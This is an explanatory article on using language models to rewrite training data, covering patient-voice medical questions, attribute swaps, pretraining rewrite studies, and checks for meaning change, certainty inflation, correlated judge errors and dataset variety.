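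> Rewrite this exam question as the patient might type it on a phone. Keep the symptoms, how long they have lasted, and any age, medicine or past illness the patient would know about. Leave out anything that only a medical examination or test would show, and list what you left out. Do not add symptoms, causes, home remedies or worries. Use 4 to 25 words, with no greeting or thanks. Match the style of the real questions below, but do not copy their content. If there is nothing left for a patient to ask, write SKIP.

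The exam question would follow, along with a few real questions drawn at random from the logs for each request. A good result would be "headache 3 days worse lying down, 34 and on the pill".

Several parts of the answer must then change. The patient can't order a scan, so the answer should advise going to an emergency department today. It should also drop "papilloedema" (swelling of the optic nerve where it enters the eye), which is jargon and doesn't appear in the new question. A student trained on an answer that mentioned it would learn to state findings it hadn't been given. Without that finding, a clot is less certain, so the answer should call it a possibility and ask about blurred vision, vomiting or weakness. The urgency and the link with the pill should stay. The teacher can write the new answer in a separate request that includes the old question and answer.

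The ban on additions and the word limit address faults that *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) measured. A Gemini model retold 1,000 medical exam cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient with money and work worries, and a patient shaped by family and tradition. The originals averaged 137 words and the clinician's versions 117, but the patients' versions averaged 261 and 301. Between 79% and 94% of the patients' versions added at least one clinically relevant detail, depending on the voice and which model judged them. Only about half still gave the patient's age as a number.

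Singh and colleagues also tested whether a question's voice affects how well models answer it. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% on the clinician's versions and 54.6% and 53.1% on the two patients' versions, which is 26% more wrong answers. In one case, "no hallucinations" in the exam text became "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" in the patient's version, and eight of 11 models then chose a form of dementia known for hallucinations. The gap shrank to 6.5 points in cases where both patients' versions gave the age and added at most one relevant detail. The researchers generated the patients' versions with more randomness than the clinician's, so voice may not explain the whole gap.

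This supports treating informal questions as a real weakness, but it also suggests a remedy that needs no new training data. When each model rewrote the patient's account as a clinical case before answering, the gap fell from 9.8 points to 4.7. The models sometimes invented plausible details when rewriting, and every question needed two model calls. A developer could still try this before paying for 850 new pairs.

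For a set this small, people could also do some of the rewording. *Am I eligible?* (2025) offers a useful example, in which patient profiles for clinical trials were rewritten in patients' language. Language models did some of the rephrasing and conveyed most of the information in a suitable tone. An annotator also looked up each medical term on MedlinePlus, a US government health site, to find a plain equivalent. The wording took account of the patient's age.

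Some evidence suggests that model-written patient questions can partly substitute for real ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to separate correct from incorrect medical claims. The classifiers were trained on exam-style questions. When tested on real patients' Reddit posts, those for the two larger language models kept most of their performance on model-written patient questions, while those for two Gemma models lost more. The posts also covered different topics, so register may not explain the whole loss.

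### Swapping an attribute or flipping a label

The simplest way to swap an attribute is with a program that copies each sentence mentioning a man or a woman and exchanges words such as "he" and "she". This fails when other details in the text depend on the person's sex. For example, swapping the sex in the headache question would produce a man on the contraceptive pill.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, shows one way to control for this. It changes the patient's gender and first name but keeps the complaint, vital signs, history, medicines and allergies the same. It excludes pregnancy and conditions such as prostate and ovarian complaints. Separate versions change only the gender or only the name, because a name may affect the model's decision on its own.

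A language model can make the swap more fluently than a program, though the benefit isn't always clear. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) compares the two on a classification task where accuracy differed by 7.2 points between genders. Adding rewrites from a language model cut the difference to 1.9 points and gave the best overall accuracy. Adding simple pronoun swaps cut it further, to 0.7 points, but overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 95.6%.

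Whether swaps reduce a language model's bias may depend on when in training they are used. In *Rewriting History* (2025), swapping pronouns in pretraining documents that mention stereotyped professions reduced gender bias in models of two sizes. The paper measured bias as how much more accurate the models were on sentences that fit a stereotype than on sentences that went against it.

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, had less success with fine-tuning. They used language models to swap words referring to gender, religion and age while checking grammar and context, and they filtered out explicit stereotypes. The data became more balanced, but models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters didn't consistently do better on bias benchmarks after training on it, possibly because a pretrained model has already learned its associations from far more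 text than fine-tuning supplies. Görge and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning on any dataset can change a bias score, so a fair test needs a comparison model fine-tuned on the same text before the swaps, which many earlier experiments lacked.

Counterfactual edits need to target the words that decide the label. *SALAD* (2025) identifies the parts of speech that matter most to a classifier's accuracy, then uses a language model to change words of those kinds, for example to turn a positive review into a negative one or a sexist comment into one that isn't. *iFlip* (2026) refines each edit over several rounds of feedback. Because an edit may fail to change the label, *Truth or Twist?* (2025) uses judge models to label the edited text in its experiments.

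*iFlip* and *Truth or Twist?* both compare a baseline classifier trained only on the original examples with one trained on those examples plus an edited version of each, so the second classifier has twice as many examples. A control trained on the original examples plus the same number of ordinary paraphrases would show how much of any gain comes from flipping the labels.

### Which prompts help most in pretraining

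Niklaus and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Hugging Face, compared rewriting prompts by training a student model for each one. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter student from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half from rewrites and half from original web pages. They used Google's Gemma 3 1B as the teacher to write the rewrites, except when testing other choices. Both the pages it rewrote and the original half came from FineWeb pages with high scores for educational value. They used the results to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens.

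The table gives each student's average over 12 benchmarks. DCLM, a filtered web dataset, scored highest of the existing datasets tested. The averages are all low, partly because the students were small and were trained on little text, so the differences between them matter more than their absolute values.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 14.83 |
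| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM, no rewriting | 13.77 |
| Continuations of the page | 13.73 |
| Guided rewrites, which plan before improving the page | 13.72 |
| Condensed paraphrases | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Lists of facts | 13.11 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
| FineWeb educational pages, no rewriting | 11.82 |
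| Textbook-style passages | 11.81 |

The teacher rewrote FineWeb pages, and every kind of rewrite except the textbook-style passages scored higher than the original pages. Even the paraphrases gained 1.3 points. Paraphrasing did not beat DCLM, which is a different set of pages, and the prompts that beat it all changed the format.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In 72 runs with different random seeds, scores for the same data had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.49. Those runs used a better teacher, SmolLM2 1.7B, and in them the table's rewrites scored about 5 points higher than the unrewritten FineWeb pages. That gain is far too large to be due to chance, but the tutorials' lead of 0.53 over DCLM could be.

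Much of the word problems' lead also comes from one benchmark. On SQuAD, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage, the student trained on word problems scored 53.8 and the DCLM student 42.6. SQuAD counts for a twelfth of the average, so it accounts for 0.94 of the 1.54-point gap between their averages. Text followed by a question and its answer looks a lot like SQuAD, and the researchers caution that matching a benchmark's format is different from being better training data.

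### How much to rewrite, and what happens to common sense

In a further experiment with SmolLM2 as the teacher, Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of rewritten text. The scores are averages over the word problems, tables, frequently asked questions and tutorials:

| Share rewritten | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.1 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 16.7 |

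Shares of rewritten text from 60% to 90% worked about equally well. Without any rewrites, the same FineWeb pages scored 11.8 (not shown in the table), so the first 10% of rewritten text brought 3.3 of the 5 points gained. It seems unlikely that so little text taught the students that many new facts. They may instead have learned how to answer questions, which the other pages rarely show.

Scores were lower when the training data contained only rewrites. With Gemma as the teacher, removing the original pages lowered the score from 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials and from 14.83 to 13.74 for tables, but only from 15.31 to 15.20 for word problems.

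The students trained on rewrites did worse than the DCLM student on two tests of common sense. HellaSwag involves choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA covers how to do practical things. With SmolLM2 as the teacher, the student trained on tables scored 7.66 on HellaSwag, against 9.25 for the DCLM student. Niklaus and colleagues attribute such losses to the rewrites being less varied than ordinary web text.

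Their results suggest that the choice of pages was the main cause. Students trained on the educational FineWeb pages alone scored only 7.51 on HellaSwag, and mixing in rewrites from Gemma left the score between 7.38 and 7.71. Mixing DCLM pages with tutorials made from DCLM pages gave a score of 9.16, almost the same as for DCLM alone. Training only on rewrites did lower the score, to between 6.05 and 6.99. A developer who keeps half the original text should therefore look first at which pages the quality filter removed.

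### Choosing a teacher

Larger teachers gave no steady improvement in the average. These results are for the word problems, and the last two rows are for the 1.2-billion-parameter student:

| Size of Gemma 3 teacher | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1.2B student | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| Average, 6.2B student | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |
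| SQuAD | 44.4 | 53.8 | 46.0 | 43.4 | 42.1 |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 10.6 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 14.3 |

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that for most prompts, teachers above 1 billion parameters don't improve results enough to justify the extra compute. That is reasonable for the average, but mathematics scores improved with every increase in teacher size, and the 1B teacher's lead over the 27B one came entirely from SQuAD. Guided rewrites, which use a long, complicated prompt, did best with a 4B teacher. A 12B teacher beat the 1B one by about a point on continuations but lost to it by 1.5 points on summaries. These results don't show that a small teacher could safely write medical answers, where one wrong sentence matters more than a benchmark average.

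Model family mattered more than model size. The next table compares teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The average score covers four prompts, while the other columns come from an audit of 10,000 outputs per teacher for the word-problem prompt. An "opening" is the first ten characters of an output.

| Teacher | Average score | Distinct openings | Outputs with the commonest opening | Correct equations |
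|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 16.55 | 1,897 | 3,235 | 57.3% |
| Falcon 3 | 15.54 | 476 | 3,733 | 71.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 14.87 | 1,627 | 1,152 | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.79 | 1,041 | 2,481 | 71.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 14.72 | 1,857 | 3,559 | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 14.49 | 40 | 7,619 | 78.9% |

Qwen followed the instructions best but produced the worst training data. In a smaller sample, all of Qwen's outputs had a clear problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. In the larger audit, 23% of the SmolLM2 outputs that were meant to be mathematical contained no digits. Given an article about the architect Paul Revere Williams, SmolLM2 generated a question about who he was, with a short biography as the answer.

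Niklaus and colleagues attribute the result to template collapse, since 7,619 of Qwen's 10,000 outputs began the same way. More broadly, they found a weak correlation of −0.29 between rigid formatting and students' scores. But the other teachers don't fit the explanation well. Falcon came second with only 476 distinct openings, while Gemma came second to last with nearly as many distinct openings as SmolLM2. The openings were also compared on only ten characters, little more than the heading "Problem:", so two outputs can share an opening and have nothing else in common. SmolLM2 also had the advantage of rewriting tasks in its instruction tuning.

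The results also don't show that wrong arithmetic is harmless, because the students were too weak at mathematics for us to learn much from their scores about damage from wrong equations. With any of these teachers, they scored between 11.2 and 11.7 on GSM8K, hardly better than the 10.9 for DCLM.

A small teacher model takes less compute. Hugging Face used SmolLM2 to generate the 486 billion tokens of FinePhrase in about 14,700 GPU-hours. The student model trained on the tables SmolLM2 generated had an average score of 17.18, the highest in the comparison.

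### Whether poor pages are worth rewriting

Quality filters discard most of the web, so rewriting the rejected pages could supply a great deal of text. Nguyen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Recycling the Web* (2025) with a method called REWIRE. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to treat each page as a rough draft, identify its purpose, plan an improvement and write a new version. They then kept the 10% of rewrites that a classifier scored highest. About 82% of these came from pages that the usual filter would have discarded.

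They trained students on the best 10% of original pages, with and without the rewrites, and averaged the results over 22 tasks:

| Student | Original pages | Rewrites only | Both | Twice as many original pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 28.9 | 27.0 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3B | 36.2 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7B | 42.0 | – | 44.5 | 42.5 |

Adding rewrites helped more than doubling the supply of web pages did. The 3B result depended on the proportions, with an equal mix of original and rewritten text scoring 36.4 and a mix with 60% original text scoring 37.5. Training on rewrites alone gave worse results than training on original pages.

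Nguyen and colleagues let the teacher add information that was not in the source, so some of the outputs are closer to new documents than rewrites. One source was spam, with phrases such as "insert excel into onenote" scattered through random words. The teacher turned it into a tidy guide with three ways to put a spreadsheet into the note-taking program OneNote, and supplied almost all of the useful content itself. Such additions may explain why the quality of the original page hardly predicted that of the rewrite (a correlation of 0.18). The 7B student's score on a test of common misconceptions rose from 23.4% to 26.6%, so the additions did not reduce its overall accuracy on that test, but nobody checked them one by one.

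The German model in *From Data to Device* also learned from such text. For blog posts, its developers prompted the teacher to make something up from the keywords if the page gave too little context. The source pages scored 1.5 to 2 out of 5 for educational value, just below the cut-off of 2. The rewrites worked as well as pages above the cut-off, but the developers didn't train a model on the original pages, which may not have been much worse to begin with.

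A study of Portuguese seems to contradict REWIRE. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) used Qwen 2.5 7B to rewrite 10 billion tokens of good pages and 10 billion of poor ones, judged by their value for education or science. Each page was rewritten in four styles: simple, encyclopedic, technical, and questions and answers. They then continued training Llama 2 7B on each set of originals with its rewrites, or on the originals alone, repeated to match the token count. On 44 Portuguese tasks, scored from 0 (guessing) to 100, rewriting added 3.4 points for good pages and only 0.5 for poor ones.

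Both studies can be right, because the students had different text beside the rewrites:

| Study | Poor pages | Teacher | Original text in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Passed basic filters, mostly outside the top 10% | Llama 3.3 70B, free to add knowledge | The best pages |
| Almeida and colleagues | Scored 0.5 to 2 out of 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The same poor pages |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Scored 0 or 1 out of 5 | Gemma 3 1B | Good or poor pages |

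Niklaus and colleagues tried both arrangements with the tutorial prompt, which makes it possible to compare them directly:

| Pages rewritten | Original text in the mix | Score | Same original text alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 14.30 | 11.82 | 2.48 |
| Poor | Poor | 9.63 | 8.83 | 0.80 |
| Poor | Good | 12.99 | 11.82 | 1.17 |

In the first two rows, as in the Portuguese study, rewriting good pages gave a much larger gain than rewriting poor ones. The last row agrees with REWIRE, where rewrites of poor pages helped when mixed with good originals. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the choice of original text.

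Niklaus and colleagues overstate their result when they say that source quality has "minimal impact" if the mix also contains good original text. Under that condition, scores for tutorials still ranged from 12.99 to 14.77 depending on the source, a wider gap than that between their best prompt and DCLM. Source quality made almost no difference for frequently asked questions (14.45 for good pages and 14.39 for poor ones), perhaps because that prompt lets the teacher supply more of the content.

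The Portuguese results have other weaknesses. Each condition had only one training run. The rewritten sets had about 40 billion different tokens while the others repeated 10 billion, so variety may account for part of the gain. The model trained on good pages alone also peaked early, and comparing the best scores reduces its disadvantage from 3.4 points to 2.5. The pattern disappeared with a 1.1-billion-parameter student, for which poor pages without rewriting and good pages with rewriting both scored 15.1.

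The hypothetical developer is well placed because its exam questions are good sources with answers attached, and it can mix the rewrites with the rest of the 20,000 pairs.

### Instruction data, smaller languages and dialects

Evidence from fine-tuning also favours starting from existing data. *Better Synthetic Data by Retrieving and Transforming Existing Datasets* (Gandhi, Gala and colleagues, 2024) introduced DataTune, which finds a public dataset and has a language model convert its examples to suit a new task. Across varied language tasks, models fine-tuned on the converted examples did 49% better than prompting with a few examples, and 34% better than earlier methods that used generated or retrieved training data. On many tasks, the converted examples were more varied and more difficult than other methods' examples. Models in 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the margin may be smaller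 now.

The benefit of making instructions more difficult is harder to isolate. Training on the harder instructions made by Du and colleagues gave much higher scores than training on the original ones, but a strong model also wrote the new set, so better responses could explain much of the rise. Training on that model's responses to the original instructions would separate the two effects.

For languages with less text, rewriting can extend a small supply of good pages, but its effect varies by skill. In the Portuguese study, the 7B model trained on good pages with rewrites scored 45.9 on tasks specific to Brazil, compared with 33.4 for the one trained on poor pages with rewrites. On general knowledge, the model trained on good pages scored 48.2 without rewrites and 44.8 with them. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the teacher distorted some facts. On social media tasks, the model trained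 on poor pages without rewrites did best, probably because those pages contain more social media language.

Developers who want a model to understand dialect or slang should therefore be wary of rewriting all their training data in textbook style. But dialect written by a teacher model may be less realistic. The three physicians who reviewed the retellings by Singh and colleagues rated the version shaped by family and tradition least realistic, at 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.89 for the clinician's version. The researchers describe their patients' voices as "controlled register templates", not portraits of real communities. To cover a dialect, a developer would need examples from its speakers for the prompt, and speakers to read the results.

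## Checking rewrites for changed meaning and lost variety

After a teacher model rewords 850 exam questions, the hypothetical developer has to check whether each rewrite still means what it should and whether the questions differ enough from each other. A person can check meaning by comparing a rewrite with its source. Lack of variety is harder to spot, because each question can be fine on its own even when half of them are nearly the same.

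### How meaning changes

Sometimes the teacher adds facts. *RePro* (2025) gives the example of a web page listing five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915. REWIRE, which treats each page as a rough draft, added loosely related material, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and so did a rewriting model trained only for quality. The assassination did happen, and added facts can help a student. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed REWIRE's output into the training data, their 7B student's score on a set of general knowledge tests rose from 51.3% to 54.3%. But a checker that has only the source can't tell a true addition from a false one, so it makes sense to ban additions in medical text.

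The teacher can also drop or strengthen a qualifier. In one chest X-ray report, the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning it seems to be at the upper end of normal. A language model simplified this to "The heart is a normal size."

A rewritten question may also be fine on its own but no longer match its answer or label. If the teacher leaves the contraceptive pill out of the headache question, an answer that links the headache to the pill makes no sense. You can't see this problem from the new question alone, so the check has to cover the question together with its answer or label.

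### Checks, roughly from cheap to expensive

A short program can enforce the 4-to-25-word limit, look for greetings, and compare numbers. If the source gives an age of 34 and a duration of three days, the rewrite should too. The program can also check names by measuring named-entity recall, the share of people, places, medicines and other named entities in the source that reappear in the rewrite.

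*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measured named-entity recall for a small rewriting model trained with a reward for being faithful to its source. On 1,000 web documents, an automatic check rated 96.1% of the model's reformatted versions faithful, compared with 34.8% before the training and 55.0% when the training left out the faithfulness reward. Named-entity recall improved less. The model kept more than 80% of the names in 76% of its outputs, up from 62% before the training. The reward didn't use named-entity recall, so recall is probably the fairer guide to how much the training helped.

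A similarity score between the embeddings of the source and the rewrite is another check that takes little compute. It detects when a rewrite is no longer on the same subject, but it can miss a change from "may cause" to "causes" because the two get nearly the same embedding.

An entailment model is a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Testing whether the rewrite follows from the source should expose additions and overstatement. For example, "the drug works" doesn't follow from "the drug may work". Testing whether the source follows from the rewrite exposes omissions, but the developer's prompt asks for some omissions, such as the swollen optic nerve, so only the first test is useful there. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a small system built on entailment was as good as a language-model judge at finding errors in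 text that had to agree with a source.

**A judge can compare the rewrite with its source.** On seven benchmarks, Kumar and colleagues also varied what judges could see. This mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the material the answers had to be consistent with, the revised answers were worse than the originals. A judge of the medical pairs therefore needs the exam question, the old answer, the list of what the teacher left out, and the new pair. For long sources, an extract may be enough, since about a tenth of the source gave almost all the benefit.

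Judges can reject a large share of generated data. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) generated question-answer pairs from German statutes, and a reviewing model that saw only the statute cut them from 31,777 to 23,905. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), roughly 20% to 50% of raw outputs were unusable at some stages.

**Execution and exact answers.** A developer can check a rewritten programming exercise by running the solution against tests, and a rewritten arithmetic problem by recomputing the answer with a program. These are the most reliable automatic checks, but somebody has to write the tests, and most text has no exact answer. The medical questions can be checked in a similar way because each has an answer key. The developer could have a strong model answer the new question without seeing the old one, then review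 the cases where it disagrees with the key. Some disagreements will be the model's mistakes, since models do worse on questions written in a patient's voice.

People can read 850 pairs, but they read too slowly to check billions of tokens. In larger projects, they read a sample, mainly to measure how often the automatic checks are wrong.

### Rewrites that sound too sure

Changes in certainty are easy to miss, because the subject, names and numbers can all survive. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often they happen. Five language models rewrote 397 sentences stating scientific findings, once as a paraphrase and once as a sentence for the *New York Times*. They also rewrote 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, as a paraphrase and in simpler language for patients. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen for their uncertainty. The table gives the share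 of rewrites that expressed more or less certainty than the source:

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

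Even plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were exceptions. On the scientific findings, both raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, but on X-rays GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama mostly lowered it. The problem was worst for the least certain scientific findings, where all the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of them.

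The news style explains part of the high rates in the second column, because journalists drop hedges too. By the same measure, human-written news versions of these findings changed the certainty 23.9% of the time, far less often than any of the models. Shortening also explains part of it, since hedges take up words, but models still changed the certainty in rewrites within one word of the source's length. Larger models from the same families were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but the two had almost the same rate on X-ray paraphrases. Switching off random sampling made the distortion worse.

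Repeated rewriting makes the problem worse in medical text. Each model paraphrased its own output until it had produced five versions. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty hardly changed. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". On the scientific findings, nearly all the change happened in the first paraphrase. A developer who cleans a medical text, then simplifies it, then changes its format should compare the final version with the original, not just with the previous version.

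### How far to trust the certainty figures

All of these rates come from a GPT-5.4 mini judge, which rated on a five-point scale which of the two texts was more certain, without being told which was the original. Belem and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the order of the texts reversed, and counted a pair as unchanged if the two ratings favoured different texts.

To validate the judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs. They agreed with each other only weakly (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average of the human answers, while a typical person's answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. So the judge is at least as good as one annotator at a comparison that people find hard.

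An earlier test with a similar prompt used sentences edited to be more certain, less certain or about the same, with 100 pairs of each kind. The judge recognised 91 of the increases and 99 of the decreases. It also reported a difference in 13 of the pairs meant to be equal, nine of them increases and four decreases. False alarms at that rate can't explain figures of 37.5% to 64%, but they could account for some of the total, and most were in the same direction as the main finding.

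Belem and colleagues repeated the analysis with a small classifier trained on human certainty ratings. It found that certainty changed in 24.7% to 36.0% of the scientific paraphrases, and increases still outnumbered decreases for four of the five models. The classifier is poor at detecting increases, so it probably understates them. The direction of the effect therefore looks reliable, but its size depends on what counts as a change. Counting only clear differences lowers the rate for news rewrites from 44.3–75.3% to 4.3–15.6%.

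Rates were lower for whole documents, at 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in X-ray reports. However, nobody has validated the whole-document version of the judge against human judgments.

The researchers partly reduced the problem by adding prompt instructions to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". Together these lowered the rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. This helps even though many sentences still change, because errors in both directions harm a student model less than consistent exaggeration does. But an overcautious answer elsewhere in the training data doesn't help a patient who reads an overconfident one, so the developer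 should add the instruction and also check each pair.

### What a filter lets through

Suppose that 8% of the teacher's rewrites are bad, and that a judge catches 80% of the bad ones but also rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 rewrites:

| | Total | Rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| Good | 920 | 46 | 874 |
| All | 1,000 | 110 | 890 |

Of the 890 that remain, 16 are bad, or 1.8%. In general, if b is the share of bad rewrites, c the share of them that the judge catches and f the share of good ones it rejects, the share of bad rewrites after filtering is

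b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The developer would have to generate about 955 pairs to keep 850, and around 15 of those 850 would still be bad. Of the rejected pairs, 42% (46 of 110) would be good, so it may be worth having someone read the rejects.

A reviewer that rejects many pairs can still keep bad ones. The reviewer of the German law questions rejected 24.8% of them. If it had the same error rates as this invented judge, the correction used earlier for rare labels would put the original share of bad pairs at (0.248 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 26%, and 7% of the pairs it kept would be bad. The actual share could be much higher or lower, depending on how often the reviewer makes mistakes.

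A second judge with the same error rates would cut the 16 bad pairs to about three if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. But the first judge already missed all 16, and the second may tend to miss the same pairs. If it caught only 20% of them, it would remove three bad pairs, leave 13, and discard another 44 good pairs.

### Judges that share the teacher's blind spots

If the teacher wrongly treats a medicine as safe in pregnancy, a judge from the same model family may make the same mistake and approve an answer that recommends it. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes this risk when GPT models judge clinical text written by other GPT models, which have similar training data and gaps in knowledge.

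*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, whereas random guessing would give 13%. Coming from the same company raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

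Judges can also favour a familiar style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write 30,000 training responses, trained student models on them, and had the same three models judge the students. For each pair of judges, they compared the win rate each judge gave its own student with the average that both judges gave that student. Judges favoured their own students by 16% to 28% when the pair included Gemini, but by no more than 2% when it was GPT-4o and Llama. A judge might likewise accept a rewrite because it is in the style of a related model, though the experiment tested students, not rewrites.

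A small check in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found no sign that judges favour text from their own model family. A DeepSeek judge gave scores about 0.12 higher than a Gemini judge, whether or not a DeepSeek model had written the text. The check compared how generously the judges scored, but did not test whether a judge misses the same errors as a writer from its own family.

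Choosing a judge from another company seems to help less with today's strongest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared the mistakes judges made when picking the better of two responses. Errors by leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average was 0.56. By the formula given earlier for repeated labels, those three judges provide as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Ten judgments from five small open models, each with two prompts, provided as much as about 3.5 independent judgments. Small models from the same family made more similar errors than those from different families on one dataset, and less similar errors on another.

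The strong judges' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the small open models. But mixing the two groups isn't an obvious improvement, because the small models are wrong so often. A majority vote of all eleven judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of judge, a cheap specialised model, tended to be wrong on the same cases as language models, so passing its doubtful cases to a language model gained little.

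A developer should still avoid using the teacher as its own judge, since a different model costs no more and sometimes catches more errors. Only a test can show how much it catches. Developers can plant errors in some good rewrites (a changed duration, a missing "may", an extra symptom), mix these with untouched ones, and count the errors each judge finds. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the test should also include bad rewrites that the teacher produced. Comparing meaning will not detect traits that a teacher passes on through rewrites that preserve the original meaning.

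### Measuring variety

An n-gram is a run of n words in a row. "Headache for three days" and "headache for two days" share one of their three 2-grams, "headache for". Measures of n-gram overlap count such matches across a dataset. Self-BLEU, for example, scores each text by how many of its n-grams appear in the other texts, then averages the scores. A high average means the dataset is repetitive. Self-BLEU detects copied phrases and template collapse well, but it misses questions that have the same meaning in different words.

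The simplest measure of lexical diversity, or variety of words, is the number of different words. This number grows with the amount of text, so a fair comparison needs equal amounts. Heaps' law describes the growth as V(n) = Kn^β, where V is the number of different words in a text of n words and K and β depend on the text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fitted the law to answers written by people and by twelve language models to the same questions. They found a β of 0.62 for people and between 0.53 and 0.58 for the models. At a million words, their curves give about 64,000 different words for people and 43,000 for Llama 3.1 70B.

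The Vendi score measures variety in any respect for which the developer can compute a similarity. *The Vendi Score* (2022), by Friedman and Dieng, adapts it from ecology, where it would answer the question of how many equally common species would be as diverse as the ones in a forest. For n texts, the developer fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The eigenvalues λ of K/n are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for the shares of the species. The score is

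exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

Take three questions: "headache 3 days worse lying down", "3 days of headache, worse when i lie down" and "can i take ibuprofen with warfarin". Suppose that the headache questions have a similarity of 0.8 and that neither resembles the third:

| | Headache 1 | Headache 2 | Ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Headache 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Ibuprofen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

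After division by 3, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.067 and 0.333. The sum in the formula is 0.853, and exp(0.853) gives a score of 2.35, so the three questions are about as varied as 2.35 completely different ones. If the two headache questions were identical, the eigenvalues would be 0.667, 0.333 and 0, and the score would be 1.89. This is slightly below 2 because one question has two copies and the other has one. For n texts, the score ranges from 1, when all are identical, to n, when no two resemble each other.

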